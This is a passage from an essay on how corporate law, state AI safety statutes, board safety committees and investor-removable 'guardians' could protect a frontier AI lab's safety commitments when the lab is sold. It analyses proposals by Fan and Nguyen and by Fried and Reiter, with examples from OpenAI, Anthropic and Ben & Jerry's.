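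The directors of a lab organized as an ordinary Nevada corporation could therefore probably accept $100 a share from a careful buyer over $110 from a careless one. Nevada gives them much of the freedom that Delaware gives directors of a public benefit corporation.

Texas law is less explicit about rival bids. Directors may consider the long- and short-term interests of the company and its shareholders, including whether "the continued independence of the corporation" would serve those interests best. The same section does not stop them from promoting "a social, charitable, or environmental purpose", even if the company's founding document does not mention one. Since 2025, a listed Texas company has been able to bar shareholders with less than 3% of its stock from suing on its behalf. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

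In both states, the law protects a board whether it wants to refuse or accept a careless buyer, and the public has no right to demand caution. A lab that relies on Delaware law should also make sure that a new owner cannot easily reincorporate it elsewhere. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's decision to reincorporate in Nevada, so shareholders who object to such a move may have little success in court.

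### Laws that apply to every owner

Most protective terms take effect only at a particular event, such as a merger or an amendment, and Goldblatt warns that steady commercial pressure may never trigger them. A statute, by contrast, applies to the lab's work every day, and the parties to a sale cannot bargain it away.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws cover large developers of the most advanced models, regardless of who owns the developer. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold, so a buyer could not avoid the law by moving a lab into a small subsidiary.

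California requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and secures its unreleased models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

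California law sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Under the law that California passed instead, a new owner who finds a lab's framework too strict can publish a weaker one and comply with that. The public would at least learn of the change, and the owner could not keep the strict version on its website while ignoring it. Outside audits in Illinois should make that kind of deception even harder.

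State laws also may not last, because legislatures can repeal them and Congress could override them with a weaker national rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety with three independent directors, all of them experts from universities, AI labs or other companies. They model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them.

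The committee would track the risks and benefits of the company's AI, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and require regular audits. It would also oversee research on controlling AI that is more capable than people. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost start-ups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the expense. To help companies find committee members, they suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, publish a list of candidates.

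The committee would make it much harder for a board to claim that it didn't know about a risk. It would be weak protection against a buyer, though, because Fan and Nguyen do not give it a veto over releases or sales. Whoever elected the board could also replace the committee's members with experts who worry less about risk. OpenAI's committee has more power because it can halt a release, and ordinary shareholders do not choose its members.

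The rule's effect would also depend on which states adopted it, since a start-up could avoid a Delaware requirement by incorporating in Nevada. SB 53 is harder to escape because it regulates what developers do. A state could likewise require a safety committee at any company that develops or sells advanced models there, wherever it is incorporated.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

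Many of these terms depend on a trustee, director or institute that can overrule investors. Fried and Reiter call them "guardians" and argue that making them impossible to remove is dangerous. Critics usually say guardians do too little because they give in to founders, staff and investors, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot give guardians a similar incentive. If nobody can dismiss them either, little stops them from acting recklessly.

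Fried and Reiter say that guardians have twice caused "double trouble", hurting investors and setting back their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in Israeli settlements, and Unilever made those sales permanent. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start rivals.

Fried and Reiter do not think that successful foundation-owned companies disprove their argument, because those foundations' missions rarely conflict with investors' interests. The Hershey Trust needs the chocolate company's profits to pay for a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the drug maker's dividends to fund research. A guardian at an AI lab, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable product.

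Fried and Reiter's solution is a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They expect the threat of removal to discourage foolish decisions. They also think investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public anger or government action. They think any company that installs guardians in future will probably want a kill switch.

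Two cases are a small sample, as the paper acknowledges, and both also fit the opposite explanation, that the guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever could bypass them. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to stay, but they could not stop the staff from leaving. The departures from OpenAI are also weak evidence, because Dario and Daniela Amodei had already left over safety in 2020, when no guardian had dismissed anyone.

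Shareholders may also use a kill switch when the lab most needs its guardians. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100 and a buyer who plans to drop its safety policy offers $140. The guardians refuse, but shareholders with 85% of the votes can remove them. Removing them would gain each shareholder $40 a share, and most will think their own votes make no difference to public safety. The buyers that guardians have the most reason to refuse are those who expect to profit most from dropping the policy, and these buyers can also afford to offer shareholders the most.

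Fried and Reiter answer that investors would hold back in a real emergency, but investors would first have to recognise one. Fan and Nguyen report that the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast without considering safety. Those employees understood the technology far better than most investors do, and many had a great deal of money at stake. Investors could just as sincerely conclude that a guardian was exaggerating.

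The kill switch would also affect guardians before anyone used it. Fear of removal might stop them from doing something reckless, but it might equally stop them from refusing a popular and dangerous deal. Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, because competitors would take up whatever those companies abandoned. That is a good argument for industry-wide safety laws, but a weaker one for letting investors remove a leading lab's guardians, because a delay there could still give competitors and governments time to respond.

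Since Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic's listing appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to founders and employees. Outside investors can therefore no longer use that power to protect themselves, which was the main reason Fried and Reiter wanted it to exist.

A lab could design a removal power that is less useful to a bidder. Investors could be allowed to remove individual trustees but not abolish the trust, and the remaining trustees or an outside institute could choose the successors. The certificate could exclude the bidder's votes, or make removal take effect only after a year, so that a bidder would have to keep its money and its offer available for that long. But the delay has a serious drawback. In November 2023 OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff within five days, and if investors had needed to wait a year to remove its board, they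 might have had nothing left to protect.
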